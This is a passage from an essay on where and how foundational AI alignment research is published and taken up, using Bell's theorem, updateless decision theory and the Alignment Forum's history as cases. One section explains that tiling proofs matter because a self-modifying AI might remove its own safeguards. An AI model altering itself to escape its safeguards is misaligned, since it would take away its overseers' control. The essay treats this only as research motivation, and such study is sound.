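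Screening for AI-written text is no better as a test of quality. *AI-Generated Papers in the NeurIPS 2026 Position Paper Track* covers submissions that argue for a view about the field instead of presenting new results. An AI-text detector gave 70.5 percent of the 971 submissions a score of at least 50 percent, compared with 28.5 percent of 536 the year before. None of 159 conference papers from before ChatGPT scored that high, so the detector seems to make few mistakes about text written entirely by people. But Kim and colleagues cite research in which detectors often classified reviews as AI-written when people had written them and only polished them with AI. AI has also written correct proofs of famous theorems, so a venue that rejected all AI-written work would lose some excellent work.

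LessWrong's moderators screen new users before their posts appear. In mid-2025, they processed about 30 new users on a typical morning and rejected more than half, mostly for poor-quality AI-written text. In many of these posts, the author claimed to have discovered a self-aware or "recursive" process while talking to a chatbot. When one user asked several chatbots where to publish such an essay, they all recommended LessWrong.

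Moderators have to make these decisions quickly, which is harder in a preparadigmatic field because a newcomer with an original idea may also use unfamiliar terms and cite nobody the moderators know. Fluent technical prose used to be a sign that the author had put some effort into the work, but now it takes none. Moderators will probably reject some good newcomers. LessWrong publicly lists the posts it rejects, so anyone who suspects that the moderators are excluding good work can check by reading the posts.

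## How results get noticed and built upon

A post that gets past the moderators and collects many votes may still have no effect on later research. Newspapers around the world covered Garrett Lisi's 2007 theory of everything, which physicists examined online and rejected, but hardly anyone developed it further. The best-known follow-up, by Jacques Distler and Skip Garibaldi, proved that the mathematical structure Lisi had chosen could not hold the known particles in the way the theory required. The attention was still useful because it reached people who could find the flaw. A correct and important result that hardly anyone notices is more worrying.

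### Bell's theorem

In 1964 John Bell, a physicist at CERN, showed that an experiment could test an assumption about quantum mechanics that most physicists regarded as a matter of philosophy. A later, simplified version of the argument uses pairs of photons, with each photon in a pair sent to a different filter. Each filter can be set to 0, 60 or 120 degrees, and a photon either passes through or doesn't. Whenever the filters have the same setting, either both photons pass or neither does. The obvious explanation is that both photons leave their source with the same predetermined result for each setting, and that nothing done to one affects the other.

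With three settings and only two possible answers, at least two settings must share an answer. So if experimenters pick two different settings at random, the photons should agree at least a third of the time. Quantum mechanics predicts that they agree only a quarter of the time.

Bell published his paper in *Physics*, a new journal that closed in 1968, because he was visiting American universities and did not want to ask his hosts to pay *Physical Review*'s author fees. Other researchers cited the paper only a few times in its first five years, but it now has well over ten thousand citations. John Clauser, then a graduate student, came across it in a library, and Abner Shimony, a philosopher and physicist, received a copy by post. In 1969 they and two colleagues published a version of Bell's result that could be tested with real equipment. Clauser and Stuart Freedman ran the first test in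 1972. The results agreed with quantum mechanics, and Clauser shared a Nobel Prize for this work in 2022.

The obscure journal probably explains only a little of the delay in the response to Bell's paper. *Physics* also published Leo Kadanoff's 1966 paper on how materials behave near a phase transition, which other physicists took up quickly. The historians Olival Freire and David Kaiser put more weight on physicists' attitudes. Many physicists thought that questions about the meaning of quantum mechanics were already settled or weren't physics, and young researchers who worked on them risked their careers. A better journal would have brought Bell more readers, but many of them would have shared these attitudes.

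The same attitudes affected what journals would print. Kaiser writes that the editor of *Physical Review* told referees to reject papers on the foundations of quantum mechanics unless they made new, testable predictions. From 1973 to 1984, many people interested in Bell's theorem wrote instead for *Epistemological Letters*, a typed newsletter that a Swiss philosophical association copied and mailed to a private list. Its editors said it wasn't a scientific journal in the ordinary sense and invited ideas not yet ready for one. Clauser later recalled that much of the early work on the theorem appeared only there.

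In 1976, for example, Bell published a more general version of his argument in the newsletter. Shimony, Clauser and Michael Horne objected that the argument assumed the experimenters' choice of settings to be independent of whatever the particles carry. Bell replied the next year, and physicists still discuss the assumption. Few people outside the mailing list could read the exchange until the journal *Dialectica* reprinted it in 1985. The newsletter helped a small group keep talking when journals were reluctant to publish their work. But it can't have first drawn attention to the theorem, because the first test of the theorem came a year before the newsletter's first issue.

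### Research debt and distillation

Even after the right people have found a result, they may struggle to use it. *Research Debt*, a 2017 essay by Chris Olah and Shan Carter, names this problem by analogy with technical debt, which programmers take on when quick fixes make a program harder to change later. Research debt is the extra work newcomers face because earlier researchers explained their ideas badly, never simplified them, chose poor notation, or published so much that it is hard to tell what matters.

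Olah and Carter's remedy was distillation, rewriting scattered results into a clear account newcomers can learn from. They thought this could take as much effort and understanding as the original discovery, but researchers could rarely make a career of it.

Suppose a clear account takes 100 hours to write. In a field with 1,000 interested readers, it has to save each of them six minutes to make up for that time. In a field with 40, it has to save each of them two and a half hours. By this count, distillation is harder to justify in a young theoretical field, although a clear account may also attract people who would otherwise have given up. In a field of any size, most of the benefit goes to readers rather than to the author who did the work.

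Olah, Carter and several colleagues founded the journal *Distill* in 2017, partly to give authors credit for this work. It published peer-reviewed articles on machine learning, often with interactive diagrams, and many were widely read. In July 2021 the editors announced a break of a year or possibly longer, and they did not resume after the year. They were volunteers and had burnt out. They had often spent a lot of time helping authors improve their articles, which made it awkward to judge those articles impartially. They had also begun to doubt that a journal was necessary, since authors could publish this kind of article on their own websites.

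*Distill* had readers and prestige, so a venue evidently needs more than these to keep distillation going. Its editors could reward a good explanation but couldn't reduce the work of producing one. Paying for a smaller piece of work may be more sustainable. For the proceedings of a 2025 alignment conference, the founders of the Alignment Journal offered one reviewer of each accepted paper $100 to turn the review discussion into a short reader's guide covering the paper's weaknesses and relation to earlier work. Such a guide helps people decide what to read, but it doesn't combine results from many papers as the Stacks Project does.

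### Putting forum posts on arXiv

Some alignment researchers have argued that many forum posts should also go on arXiv. Academics are more willing to cite a paper than a post, and they find papers through databases such as Google Scholar, which cover arXiv much better than forums. One supporter, who used to summarize research for governments and companies, almost always left out work that wasn't in such databases.

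There is little evidence on how much difference it makes to turn a forum post into a paper. One researcher described three forum projects that had become arXiv papers. The first, on Goodhart's law (the tendency of a measure to become less reliable once people aim at it), had seven citations in its first year and another 50 over the next few years. The other two had been up for about a year, and Google had not yet indexed any citations of them. The Goodhart's law paper also had the widest appeal of the three, and nobody knows how many people would have cited the original post. Google Scholar covers forums poorly, so its counts may also miss researchers who used a post that had no paper version.

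Supporters of converting posts into papers thought a submission could take less than an hour if everything went well. But one author who kept a log spent 89 hours converting a post that had taken perhaps 20 hours to write, and a colleague spent another 20 to 60. The Goodhart paper took about 100 hours of further work. The colleague thought the new text, figures and citations were improvements, but that the more scholarly style and the struggle with page margins wasted time. These figures are from around 2022. AI can now do most of the formatting, so a conversion should take less time, but an author still has to decide what the argument is missing.

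arXiv's moderators may also reject the finished paper. One researcher submitted an analysis of grokking, in which a neural network suddenly learns a general rule long after memorising its examples. The first version was a printout of the web page, and the moderators replied that arXiv doesn't accept blog posts. They then rejected a properly typeset version without giving a reason. They also turned down a book-length introduction to the safety of brain-like AI, whose author put it on another archive. Meanwhile a mathematician with 28 papers on arXiv had never had a problem and usually finished a submission in under 15 minutes.

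These reports come from people who happened to join one discussion, so they can't show how often arXiv rejects converted posts. They do suggest that it helps to know what a paper in the field normally looks like. Independent researchers are less likely to know this and more likely to have posted on a forum. arXiv's new monthly limit on submissions also slows anyone with many old posts to convert.

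### Updateless decision theory from 2009 to 2025

Wei Dai proposed what became known as updateless decision theory (UDT) on LessWrong in August 2009. Under most theories of rational choice, an agent should choose the best action given everything it has observed. An updateless agent instead does what it would have wanted to commit to before it knew which situation it would face. Suppose a being that can predict you perfectly tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, the being asks you for $10. If it lands tails, the being gives you $100, but only if you would have paid after heads. The coin lands heads. Paying now gains you nothing, so an agent that follows the usual theories refuses. An updateless agent pays, because a policy of paying yields an average of ½ × $100 − ½ × $10 = $45, while a policy of refusing yields nothing.

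Readers could easily find the idea from the start. Dai (2009) wrote it up in *Towards a New Decision Theory* because Eliezer Yudkowsky seemed unlikely to publish a related theory soon. People on the forum were already discussing Yudkowsky's theory, and one commenter asked how anyone was supposed to follow references to something unpublished. About thirty later posts link to Dai's, the most recent from 2025.

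Dai found a flaw in the theory within six months. It appears when an agent must press a red or a green button twice, and forgets its first choice before making the second. The agent gets $10 for pressing green both times, $5 for red both times, and nothing otherwise. The original theory, UDT 1.0, picks the best response to each situation separately. If the agent assigns probability *q* to its other choice being green, green is worth 10*q* dollars and red 5(1 − *q*). It therefore presses red whenever *q* is below one third, and may end up with $5 instead of $10. Dai's corrected version, UDT 1.1, chooses a whole policy at once and presses green both times.

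The table shows some of the main steps, with the earlier dates mostly from Issa Rice's *Timeline of decision theory*.

| Date | Step | Where it appeared |
|---|---|---|
| March 2009 | Vladimir Nesov describes the coin problem | LessWrong |
| August 2009 | Dai proposes the theory | LessWrong |
| February 2010 | Dai corrects it | LessWrong |
| April 2010 | Gary Drescher poses a harder test case | A closed mailing list, then LessWrong in May 2011 |
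| 2011 | Dai proposes a further version, UDT2 | The same closed list, then public posts in 2013 and 2014 |
| 2013 | Stuart Armstrong points out a way around an obstacle to proofs about self-modifying agents | LessWrong |
| 2016 | Scott Garrabrant and colleagues develop a theory of uncertainty about mathematics | arXiv |
| March 2025 | Abram Demski and two colleagues prove that updateless agents need not modify themselves | A paper for ILIAD, a conference on the theory of alignment |
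| 2025 | Demski extends the result | A paper for the next ILIAD conference |

Researchers repeated some of this work. After Dai proposed UDT2 on the closed list, other people made similar proposals in public, and Dai pointed out the resemblance in 2014 and 2016. People also kept re-explaining the basic theory. *Another attempt to explain UDT* (2010) was at least the second such post that year, *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory* (McAllister, 2011) condensed the corrected version into a few pages of mathematics, and new explanations were still appearing in 2024. Not all repetition is wasteful, though. One commenter in 2010 had deliberately avoided most of the earlier posts to see whether they could work out a theory alone.

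At about the same time, the philosopher Meacham had a similar idea. His *Binding and Its Consequences* (2010) discussed agents who come to disaster because they can't commit in advance, and described a "cohesive" decision rule. Alignment researchers who compared it with Dai's theory years later found the two very close, except that Meacham did not treat the agent as an algorithm. The paper was peer reviewed and appeared in *Philosophical Studies*, a respected journal, but philosophers seem to have discussed the rule very little, and it did not get much further than Dai's theory did through the forum.

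An attempt to bring the two literatures together also failed. In 2017 Yudkowsky and Nate Soares posted a paper on arXiv about functional decision theory, a close relative of Dai's theory. A philosophy journal rejected it after a round of revisions. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz, who had reviewed it, published his referee report as *On Functional Decision Theory* to explain why the theory was gaining so little ground among philosophers. Yudkowsky and Soares judged a decision theory by how well its users do, but Schwarz thought people can do better by choosing irrationally if somebody has arranged to reward irrational people.

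### The first proofs

*Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) proves theorems about when an updateless agent has no reason to turn itself into a different kind of agent. Researchers call this property reflective consistency, or tiling. It matters for safety because an AI system that wanted to change itself might remove its own safeguards. As far as Demski and colleagues knew, these were the first published theorems of this kind for updateless decision theory (UDT), more than fifteen years after Dai proposed the theory in a post.

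Their proof for UDT 1.1 takes only a few lines. For every policy that involves self-modification, there is another that produces the same outward behaviour without it. If rewards depend only on outward behaviour, the two policies do equally well, so self-modification is never strictly better.

Someone could have written this down in 2010, since a commenter had remarked in 2009 that updateless theories are reflectively consistent more or less by definition. Perhaps nobody published a proof because it seemed too obvious to earn credit, like the clarifications that Soares could not get published in AI venues.

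Demski and colleagues didn't find this proof very satisfying either. UDT 1.1 fixes every choice in a single calculation, so the agent never has to trust a later self whose choices it can't predict. Real agents have to work out what to do as situations arise, which is closer to UDT 1.0. The most informative theorem covers this case, with an agent that knows only that its later choices will follow the same rule. But the theorem needs five assumptions, one of which is that the agent knows how good a choice will be before knowing what the choice is. Demski and colleagues compare this to knowing the value of your next chess move before you have found it. They describe their results as sketches.

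Earlier researchers had also faced technical obstacles. In 2013 Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff studied agents that act only on what they can prove, and ran into Löb's theorem, which makes it hard for such an agent to trust another that reasons by the same rules. Armstrong noticed the same year that agents that reason with probabilities don't face this obstacle, but didn't prove that such agents could trust themselves. Good mathematical tools for agents that reason about themselves also took years to develop.

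When *Seeking Collaborators* (Demski, 2024) was written, Demski knew of nobody else still working on tiling, and thought this was partly because the results were so far from practical use. Demski had no funding for the project at the time. Many results were unpublished, and a main aim was to bring a few newcomers up to date with them. Norman Hsia and Paul Rapoport joined through the resulting training programme and became co-authors.

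The basic ideas had remained available on the forum. Of the 16 works that Demski and colleagues cite, five are LessWrong posts and three are reports or drafts from MIRI. But they also drew on work that two people had done during a MIRI internship, and on an unpublished construction by Sam Eisenstat, which they describe in an appendix. An outsider would have had trouble finding out about either. The difficulty of the problem and the shortage of people probably explain more of the delay than the venues do, although unpublished results must also have made it harder for newcomers to join the work.

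Progress was faster once there was a theorem to improve. In *Communication & Trust Writing Notes*, Demski (2025) traces the follow-up paper to a talk at a Carnegie Mellon University conference, where Garrabrant suggested letting different instances of the agent communicate. Demski began with a proof sketch that turned out to be wrong, discarded several drafts, and used the AI model Claude 4 to help with the details. The first paper treated self-modification as a special kind of action that always works as expected. In *Understanding Trust Project Update*, Demski (2026) explains that the second paper allows any action to have some chance of disrupting the agent's reasoning. A later paper, *Tiling Without Omniscience*, weakens the assumption that Demski and colleagues had compared to chess. It allows the agent's estimates to be wrong, as long as the average error shrinks towards zero as the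 agent learns.

### Wentworth and Kwa on how a paradigm begins

Alignment researchers disagree about whether explanations or results do more to create a paradigm. John Wentworth, who works on the theory of agents and abstraction, advises newcomers to expect to spend a lot of effort explaining their tools, plans, and "frames" (ways of seeing the problem). He thinks that in a field without a shared frame, this work is necessary for spreading ideas and eventually forming a paradigm.

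Thomas Kwa, who has done research at MIRI, thinks this advice misunderstands Kuhn. On Kwa's reading, a paradigm forms when one group's approach solves problems that the other groups already consider important, not when researchers explain their frames to one another until they settle on an average. Kwa suggests talking to researchers from each school mainly to find out which problems they care about, then working on those problems with one's own methods. Kwa accepts that people need time to develop these methods first.

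Kuhn's text supports Kwa, since it describes paradigms as achievements that win over an enduring group and leave its members plenty of problems to solve. Bell's theorem had some of these qualities. Physicists with opposite views of quantum mechanics could accept the proof, and it gave experimenters something to measure. But few people could use Bell's paper until Clauser, Shimony and their colleagues had restated it for real equipment.

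Forums may also be a poor place to follow Wentworth's advice. One alignment researcher, who treats arXiv as a main venue, complained that the Alignment Forum rewards people more for attacking someone else's paradigm than for proposing a useful one. After about twenty such attacks, the researcher could usually guess how the next would go.

Kwa's advice is hardest to follow when the schools have no important problem in common, or don't agree on what would solve it. Demski had this difficulty with some friends, who still saw no appeal in updateless decision theory after Demski had published two papers of theorems. Demski writes in *Coherent Care* (2026) that one of them seems to think the theories answer different questions: updateless theories are about which policy is best to have, and ordinary theories are about which action is best to take now. Someone who believes this can accept every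 theorem about policies and still see no reason to pay the $10.

Demski responded much as Wentworth would recommend, with a long essay on what a decision problem is and when it is fair to judge a theory by one. Demski argues that an agent's separate decisions should serve a common purpose, so a theory of action that makes them work against one another gives bad advice. This argument is about what a good theory should do, so another proof could not have replaced it. The essay did not bring quick agreement, and several comments discussed whether Demski's examples made sense.

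## Where foundational alignment research has been published since 2009

Wei Dai proposed updateless decision theory in a LessWrong post in 2009, and Demski and colleagues proved theorems about it in a paper for a specialist conference in 2025. Between those dates, people working on the foundations of alignment changed their main meeting place several times. They could also send papers to arXiv, conferences and journals throughout.

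| Venue | Opened | Who could post | Size | Main subjects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LessWrong | 2009 | Anyone with an account | About 28,000 posts by March 2022 | Rationality, philosophy, AI and much else |
| Closed email list | By 2010 | Members, who were also the only readers | Not public | Decision theory |
| Intelligent Agent Foundations Forum | 2014 | People MIRI invited, and more contributors from March 2015 | Six authors wrote the eight early posts MIRI highlighted | Mathematical work related to MIRI's research agenda |
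| Alignment Forum | 2018 | 50 to 100 members directly, and others with approval | About 2,000 posts and 9,000 comments by August 2021 | All approaches to alignment |

### LessWrong and the email list

Eliezer Yudkowsky founded LessWrong as a group blog about how to think more clearly. Posts on decision theory appeared there among posts on psychology, ethics and self-improvement, so they reached people who weren't looking for them. But the mixture put off some academics. Researchers whom MIRI sent to the site wondered why people were discussing polyamory, cryonics and Harry Potter next to decision theory.

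Discussion on the closed email list stayed on one subject, but outsiders could wait a year or more to hear about members' ideas, as they did with Dai's UDT2.

### MIRI's forum

In 2014 Benja Fallenstein, a researcher at MIRI, opened a still-unnamed forum for foundational alignment research. Anyone could read it, but only invited people could post or comment. Fallenstein explained in *Welcome!* (2014) that such research had never been entirely on topic at LessWrong, and that a separate forum would make interesting new work easier to find and discuss.

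Fallenstein also hoped to share results faster. MIRI hadn't written up several results, mostly because a stand-alone report would have to explain why anyone should care. One was that no decision theory succeeds on every "fair" problem, but that a version of updateless decision theory succeeds on any provably fair problem if it can search through long enough proofs. People who already knew the background could understand this from a short post, just as parts of Thurston's proof had been quick to explain to such people in his field.

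One of the first commenters warned that mathematical discussions are slow because readers need time to digest a proposal, and told authors not to be discouraged by silence.

MIRI launched the forum publicly in March 2015, after several months of private activity, and opened it to more contributors. *Welcome, new contributors!* (2015), by Patrick LaVictoire, says that many early users came from the closed email list or had written relevant posts on LessWrong. MIRI wanted the forum to be as focused on these topics as the list was and to support mathematical collaboration, but also to let newcomers see the work and join in.

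### The rule about formal work

People on LessWrong objected to two exclusions in LaVictoire's first version of the rules. One was anything that nobody could yet "usefully" formalise or model mathematically. A commenter pointed out that this might exclude discussion of how to formulate an idea, including work on informal examples to find the principles behind them. It might also encourage "cargo cult formalization", in which authors add mathematics to look rigorous without making anything clearer.

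LaVictoire had wanted to allow partly formal topics and asked for better wording. Someone suggested prohibiting only what he didn't want, and the final rule excluded "non-technical philosophizing" instead. This was an improvement for a field that was still choosing its definitions, but moderators had to decide what counted as technical, and authors could still expect more respect for a theorem than for a half-formed definition.

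The other disputed exclusion was recent advances in AI and machine learning. One critic called this exclusion an ivory tower and argued that theory and practice usually advance together. The critic suggested that engineers could learn how to make a system respect its creators' values by starting with problems such as recommendation systems that show whisky advertisements to alcoholics. The critic also thought MIRI's models of agents with unlimited computing power would have little to do with real AI, which might arrive within 10 to 15 years.

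A MIRI researcher replied that a small experiment on learning values would be on topic. The researcher thought a problem should be easier to solve with unlimited computing power, and that it was hard to say much about the realistic version before making progress on the easier one. LaVictoire changed this rule too, so that it excluded general advances in AI only if the author didn't apply them to the forum's subjects.

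The critic's forecast looks much better now than it did in 2015. But the critic also expected advanced AI to be a collection of special-purpose techniques, while the leading systems of 2026 are general-purpose neural networks. Neither side's expectations about future AI were a reliable guide to what a venue should exclude.

### The Alignment Forum

The next change of venue broadened the subject again. In July 2018, the LessWrong team began testing a replacement for MIRI's forum. *Announcing AlignmentForum.org Beta* (2018) said the old site was hard to maintain and hard for new researchers to join. It also said that AI had changed and that agent foundations was only one approach to alignment, so the conversation needed to include researchers taking other approaches.

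The AI Alignment Forum opened in October 2018. Oliver Habryka explained in *Announcing the new AI Alignment Forum* (2018) that a field has to balance discussion among specialists against public discussion that helps newcomers learn and prove themselves. The team chose a forum over a journal or conference partly for speed. *Welcome & FAQ!* (2021), an updated guide to the site, describes the field as preparadigmatic and argues that immediate publication, ratings from many readers and easy linking were the best way for the field to develop good standards.

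The Alignment Forum shares its software and database with LessWrong. Everything on the forum also appears on LessWrong, where anyone with an account can comment. Forum members can promote any LessWrong post or comment to the forum. Each site has its own karma score. LessWrong shows both scores, while the forum shows only its own.

When someone who isn't a member of the AI Alignment Forum posts a proof on LessWrong, readers there can comment on it immediately. If a member promotes the proof, it also appears on the forum, and the author can reply to comments on both sites. Researchers who read only the forum see the proof but not every LessWrong comment, while newcomers can read all the comments on LessWrong. The forum score is meant to show what specialists think of the proof, even if it is much more or less popular with everyone else.

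Posts could contain anything a researcher would say to a colleague in the lab or at a workshop, and they didn't have to look like papers. During the beta test, 34 users rated how often they wanted to see different kinds of post, from 1 (once a year) to 5 (a third of all posts). They wanted work from more than one school, rating new theoretical research 4.4 on average and new machine learning research 4.2. Informal discussion of research methods and assumptions averaged 4.1, and clearer explanations of earlier research averaged 3.7.

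Some early users disliked the new arrangement. One thought that marking members' contributions on LessWrong created a visible class system and asked the team to at least "hide our lack of worth from us". Others couldn't keep up when participants in a MIRI summer programme all posted their ideas on the same day. The organisers had expected far fewer posts because the previous year's writing day had produced about two.

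The new, broader forum's software was also worse for mathematics at first. If an author copied an equation and edited the copy, the original changed too. On the old forum, theorists could write in an ordinary mathematical editor, paste in the text, and later reuse it in a paper. The team soon added better support for this to the new forum.

### Becoming a member

The forum had between 50 and 100 full members in 2021, about as many as at its launch. They could post and comment without review. The team intended to add members slowly, and working professionally on alignment was not enough to qualify.

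Outsiders could not easily see how the Alignment Forum's team chose members. In *How does one get invited to the Alignment Forum*, a moderator recalled approving three or four people while going through old applications before a writing day. The expected ways to become a member were to write comments that members promoted, to do good alignment work under a name the moderator recognised, or to attend certain events.

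In 2021 a doctoral student who studied the inner workings of neural networks complained publicly in *The Alignment Forum should have more transparent membership standards*. The student had applied for membership three times without getting a reply. The moderators answered only when Owen Shen, a member who was writing a long review of research with the student, contacted them. The student took about six months to learn that the usual way to become a member was to post on LessWrong and wait. When Shen posted their review, a software bug prevented the student from replying to comments on the forum.

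The student thought the forum was losing useful contributors and might confirm many academics' view that AI safety was a fringe subject. The student also thought it odd to make researchers go through a site about rationality, and had found it easier to get a safety paper into an AI conference than to get the review onto the forum.

A member of the forum's team apologised and explained that the team used applications only to help decide the next round of invitations. Members were more like curators than authors, because each could promote other people's work, and most people with posts on the forum were not members. Before the launch, nearly all the researchers the team consulted had said they wouldn't want to take part in an open forum. The team had considered trial memberships but expected people to resent losing them. It had also rejected a submission queue, because authors might wait days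 for any response.

The comparison with curators is a good reason to be selective about members, but members could also post and comment directly, and someone can do that well without being a good curator. In August 2021 the team partly separated these powers by letting anyone submit work to the forum. Submissions appear on LessWrong immediately, so people can get comments while they wait for a decision. Moderators promised to decide within three days and to explain each rejection in at least a sentence.

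The team member also told the student that their record didn't yet meet the standard for membership, but admitted that the moderators might have a blind spot. Research on the inner workings of neural networks often appeared in ordinary computer science venues, which the moderators didn't follow closely. In a field with several schools, curators need to know each school's work well enough to recognise a good contribution, so publishing clearer standards would not have fixed the problem.

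Promotion could also cause problems for authors. One LessWrong contributor complained that members had promoted a haphazard selection of the contributor's work, and worried that people who read only the forum would get the wrong impression of it.

### Conferences, journals and arXiv

The forums were always small compared with academic machine learning. According to figures in *Whose Safety?* (2026), NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR together accepted 3,669 papers in 2020 and 12,319 in 2025. A paper at one of these conferences can reach many people who never read LessWrong, but it has to meet the standards of reviewers who mostly work on other subjects.

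*The perils of AI safety's insularity*, a Transformer article about AI safety's separate system for training, funding and publishing researchers, reports why some researchers avoid these conferences. David Krueger, who studies AI at the University of Montreal, said that researchers outside universities had told him they already worked with everyone they wanted to talk to, didn't know how to write machine learning papers, or were too busy. Marius Hobbhahn, head of the safety organisation Apollo Research, objected that even the fastest conferences take about three months. He thought three months in research on the newest AI models was like three years elsewhere.

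Speed is a weaker reason to avoid review in foundational research. A theorem about idealised agents doesn't become obsolete when a company releases a new model, and researchers took more than fifteen years to publish proofs about updateless agents anyway. If advanced AI is coming soon, a three-month delay in sharing the theorem may still matter, but authors can avoid most of that delay by posting the paper on arXiv before review.

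Avoiding academic venues also has drawbacks. Transformer reports that researchers in natural language processing were frustrated with newcomers who studied the inner workings of language models without reading the existing literature, and so reinvented its methods. Academic reviews can also miss work published elsewhere. *AI Safety for Everyone* (2025), a review of peer-reviewed research, left out LessWrong and the Alignment Forum, though it acknowledged that they were central to some communities. A reader who relied on that review would miss most of the discussion of updateless decision theory.

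Theorists have had few academic venues of their own. The conference that published Demski's work on updateless agents is recent, and the Alignment Journal opened for submissions only in October 2026 (MacKinlay, Murfet and colleagues, 2026, *The Alignment Journal*).

### Counting posts and papers

*Understanding AI alignment research* (Kirchner, Smith and colleagues, 2022) analysed 2,138 Alignment Forum posts and 707 arXiv papers. The number published each year on the two sites had grown from fewer than 20 to more than 400 in about five years. Forum posts usually had one author and almost always fewer than five, while a few arXiv papers had more than 60. Part of this difference arose because most forum users couldn't list co-authors until 2019.

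Kirchner and colleagues used a language model to place texts with similar titles and opening paragraphs near one another, then divided them into five groups. They chose a name for each group by looking at who wrote most in it. Theoretical work tended to appear on the forum and applied work on arXiv.

| Group | Posts and papers | Total for the five most prolific authors | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
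| Foundations | 988 | 444 | 45% |
| AI that acts in an environment | 567 | 163 | 29% |
| Learning human values | 670 | 165 | 25% |
| Governance | 383 | 70 | 18% |
| AI used as a tool, such as language models | 593 | 75 | 13% |

The shares are approximate because they count a paper twice if two of the five authors wrote it together, and because the groups add up to more than the 2,845 texts in the main collection. Even so, a few people clearly dominated foundational research. Stuart Armstrong alone wrote 154 of the 988 texts in that group, or nearly one in six. This concentration makes the field easy to follow by reading a handful of authors, but output can fall sharply if two or three of them stop writing.

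The counts also depend on what is easy to collect. In the original data, the number of arXiv papers fell steeply after 2019 while the number of forum posts kept increasing. Kirchner and colleagues suspected that they had missed recent papers, so they trained a program to recognise alignment research and ran it on arXiv's AI section. With the papers it found included, alignment research grew as fast on arXiv as on the forum. The program was far from perfect at distinguishing alignment papers from the other AI papers that alignment papers cite, so the corrected curve is also uncertain.

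These data end in March 2022, and later counts cover different kinds of work. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (2025) counted papers on the safety and reliability of generative AI from January 2020 to March 2025. After adjusting for shared authorship, it attributed 438 to academic institutions and 255 to companies. These made up 14 percent of the academic institutions' papers on generative AI and 20 percent of the companies'. The companies' safety and reliability papers, and the citations to them, were concentrated in alignment and in testing and evaluation. A proof about an idealised agent would probably not count as research on generative AI, so these figures can't show whether foundational research grew or shrank.

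Counting forum posts has become less informative since then. Lightcone Infrastructure, which runs LessWrong and the Alignment Forum, reported in December 2025 that new content on LessWrong had more than tripled that year. Much of it broke the site's rules on AI-written text.

### The culture around the forums

In *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (2024), Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues studied the communities that grew up around effective altruism, concern for the long-term future and the risk of human extinction. They argue that these communities have merged into one "epistemic community", with shared values and ways of producing knowledge. They looked at four of its activities, which help to sustain one another: online forums and career advice, forecasts about AI, safety research, and prize competitions. For example, a student might find the subject through a forum, take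 a job at an AI company, and keep reading the forum for research ideas.

According to Navaie's summary of the study, close networks and shared jargon help this community gain influence, but the community relies heavily on trust and reputation and risks becoming intellectually uniform. Membership of the Alignment Forum similarly depended on trust. When someone posted the study's abstract on LessWrong, one reader complained that they couldn't find the main point, which may reflect how hard it is to write for both audiences.

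A preparadigmatic field can have a single epistemic community, because people can agree on why research matters and still disagree on what would count as progress. Demski and the friends who saw no appeal in updateless decision theory could easily have belonged to the same community in Ahmed's sense. If so, a forum's members might be too uniform in their values and too divided in their methods. Inviting more schools of alignment research would help less with the uniformity of values than with the division over methods.

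Ahmed and colleagues did not examine other research communities in depth, so their study can't show that AI safety is more insular than, say, string theory. The study also covers much more than foundational research. Researchers who leave the forums for academic venues may be exchanging one set of pressures for another. Jenna Burrell and Jacob Metcalf, who edited the journal issue in which the study appeared, argue in its introduction that the wealth and ideology of a few industrialists limit what people can say in mainstream computer science publications (quoted in Hendrix, 2024, *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power*).

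### Whether the venues made a difference

Alignment research grew quickly after the Alignment Forum opened, but not necessarily because of it. If Kirchner and colleagues' correction is right, alignment papers on arXiv increased just as fast. The forum may have encouraged some of those papers, but a simpler explanation is that more people were working on alignment and publishing in both places.

Funding and AI itself were changing too. The forum's founders cited changes in AI as one reason for building it. More recently, Transformer reports that applications to a leading training programme for alignment researchers grew about twentyfold in three years, and that Coefficient Giving, the largest funder it describes and its own main funder, has put more than $205 million into work on advanced AI since January 2024. MIRI, which had built the previous forum, announced in 2018 that it would keep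 most new research private. The public record of foundational work after 2018 therefore reflects MIRI's secrecy as well as the new forum's design.

Existing research can also lead people to create a venue. MIRI built its forum for people who were already working on decision theory, so the large amount of theory posted there is not evidence that forums make people more theoretical. Because there are so few prolific authors, one person's change of interest could also look like the effect of a new venue.

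The evidence is better for a narrower claim, that the Alignment Forum made the field easier to learn. Its team arranged for researchers to write introductory series for the launch, so the forum is partly responsible for them. Lightcone estimates that learning enough from public material to contribute took over 200 hours in 2017, if it was possible at all, and 20 to 30 hours by 2020. Rohin Shah, who wrote one of the series, judged in 2020 that the forum had improved the field's teaching materials from 0.1 to 3 out of 10. All these figures are estimates, and Lightcone published them in an appeal for donations. A newcomer who followed the forum's reading list in late 2021 found its first series, on the theory of agents, a confusing place to start. Others later complained that the list was out of date.

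The team also thinks the forum would never have attracted enough regular users without its connection to LessWrong, because earlier alignment forums had failed to keep theirs. This is plausible, since people rarely check several sites. But the move from MIRI's forum also changed the software, the range of subjects and the people in charge, so it can't show how much the connection mattered.

The submission queue that opened in August 2021 would be a better test, because it changed one rule on a known date. Lightcone could compare how much work by non-members reached the forum before and after, how many of those authors kept contributing, and how often later posts built on their work.

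## Which lessons from online mathematics apply to foundational alignment research

The successes of online mathematics suggest a plan for alignment research. The argument for it has two premises and a conclusion:

1. Online mathematics succeeded because its projects had a fixed statement to work on, cheap ways to check contributions, separable pieces, a visible measure of progress, and participants with a shared background.
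2. Foundational alignment research has these features or can acquire them.
3. Venues built on the same plan should therefore work for foundational alignment research.

The premise about mathematics is roughly right, although Polymath1 succeeded without a measure of progress, and the problem's difficulty also mattered. The premise about alignment research is true of only some problems, as comparing a precise problem with an open-ended one shows.

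### The no-coincidence conjecture

Timothy Gowers, who started the Polymath projects, has asked why mathematicians believe some statements they can't prove. For instance, nobody has proved that each digit makes up a tenth of the decimal expansion of π, but most mathematicians expect it. Gowers suggests that they rely on the principle that when an apparently outrageous coincidence happens in mathematics, there is a reason for it. If 11 percent of the digits were 3s, there ought to be an explanation, even if it fell short of a proof.

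The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit that works on alignment theory, wants to explain neural networks' behaviour from their internal structure. This may be impossible if networks can do surprising things for no reason. ARC's *A computational no-coincidence principle* therefore proposes a version of Gowers's principle that is precise enough to be true or false.

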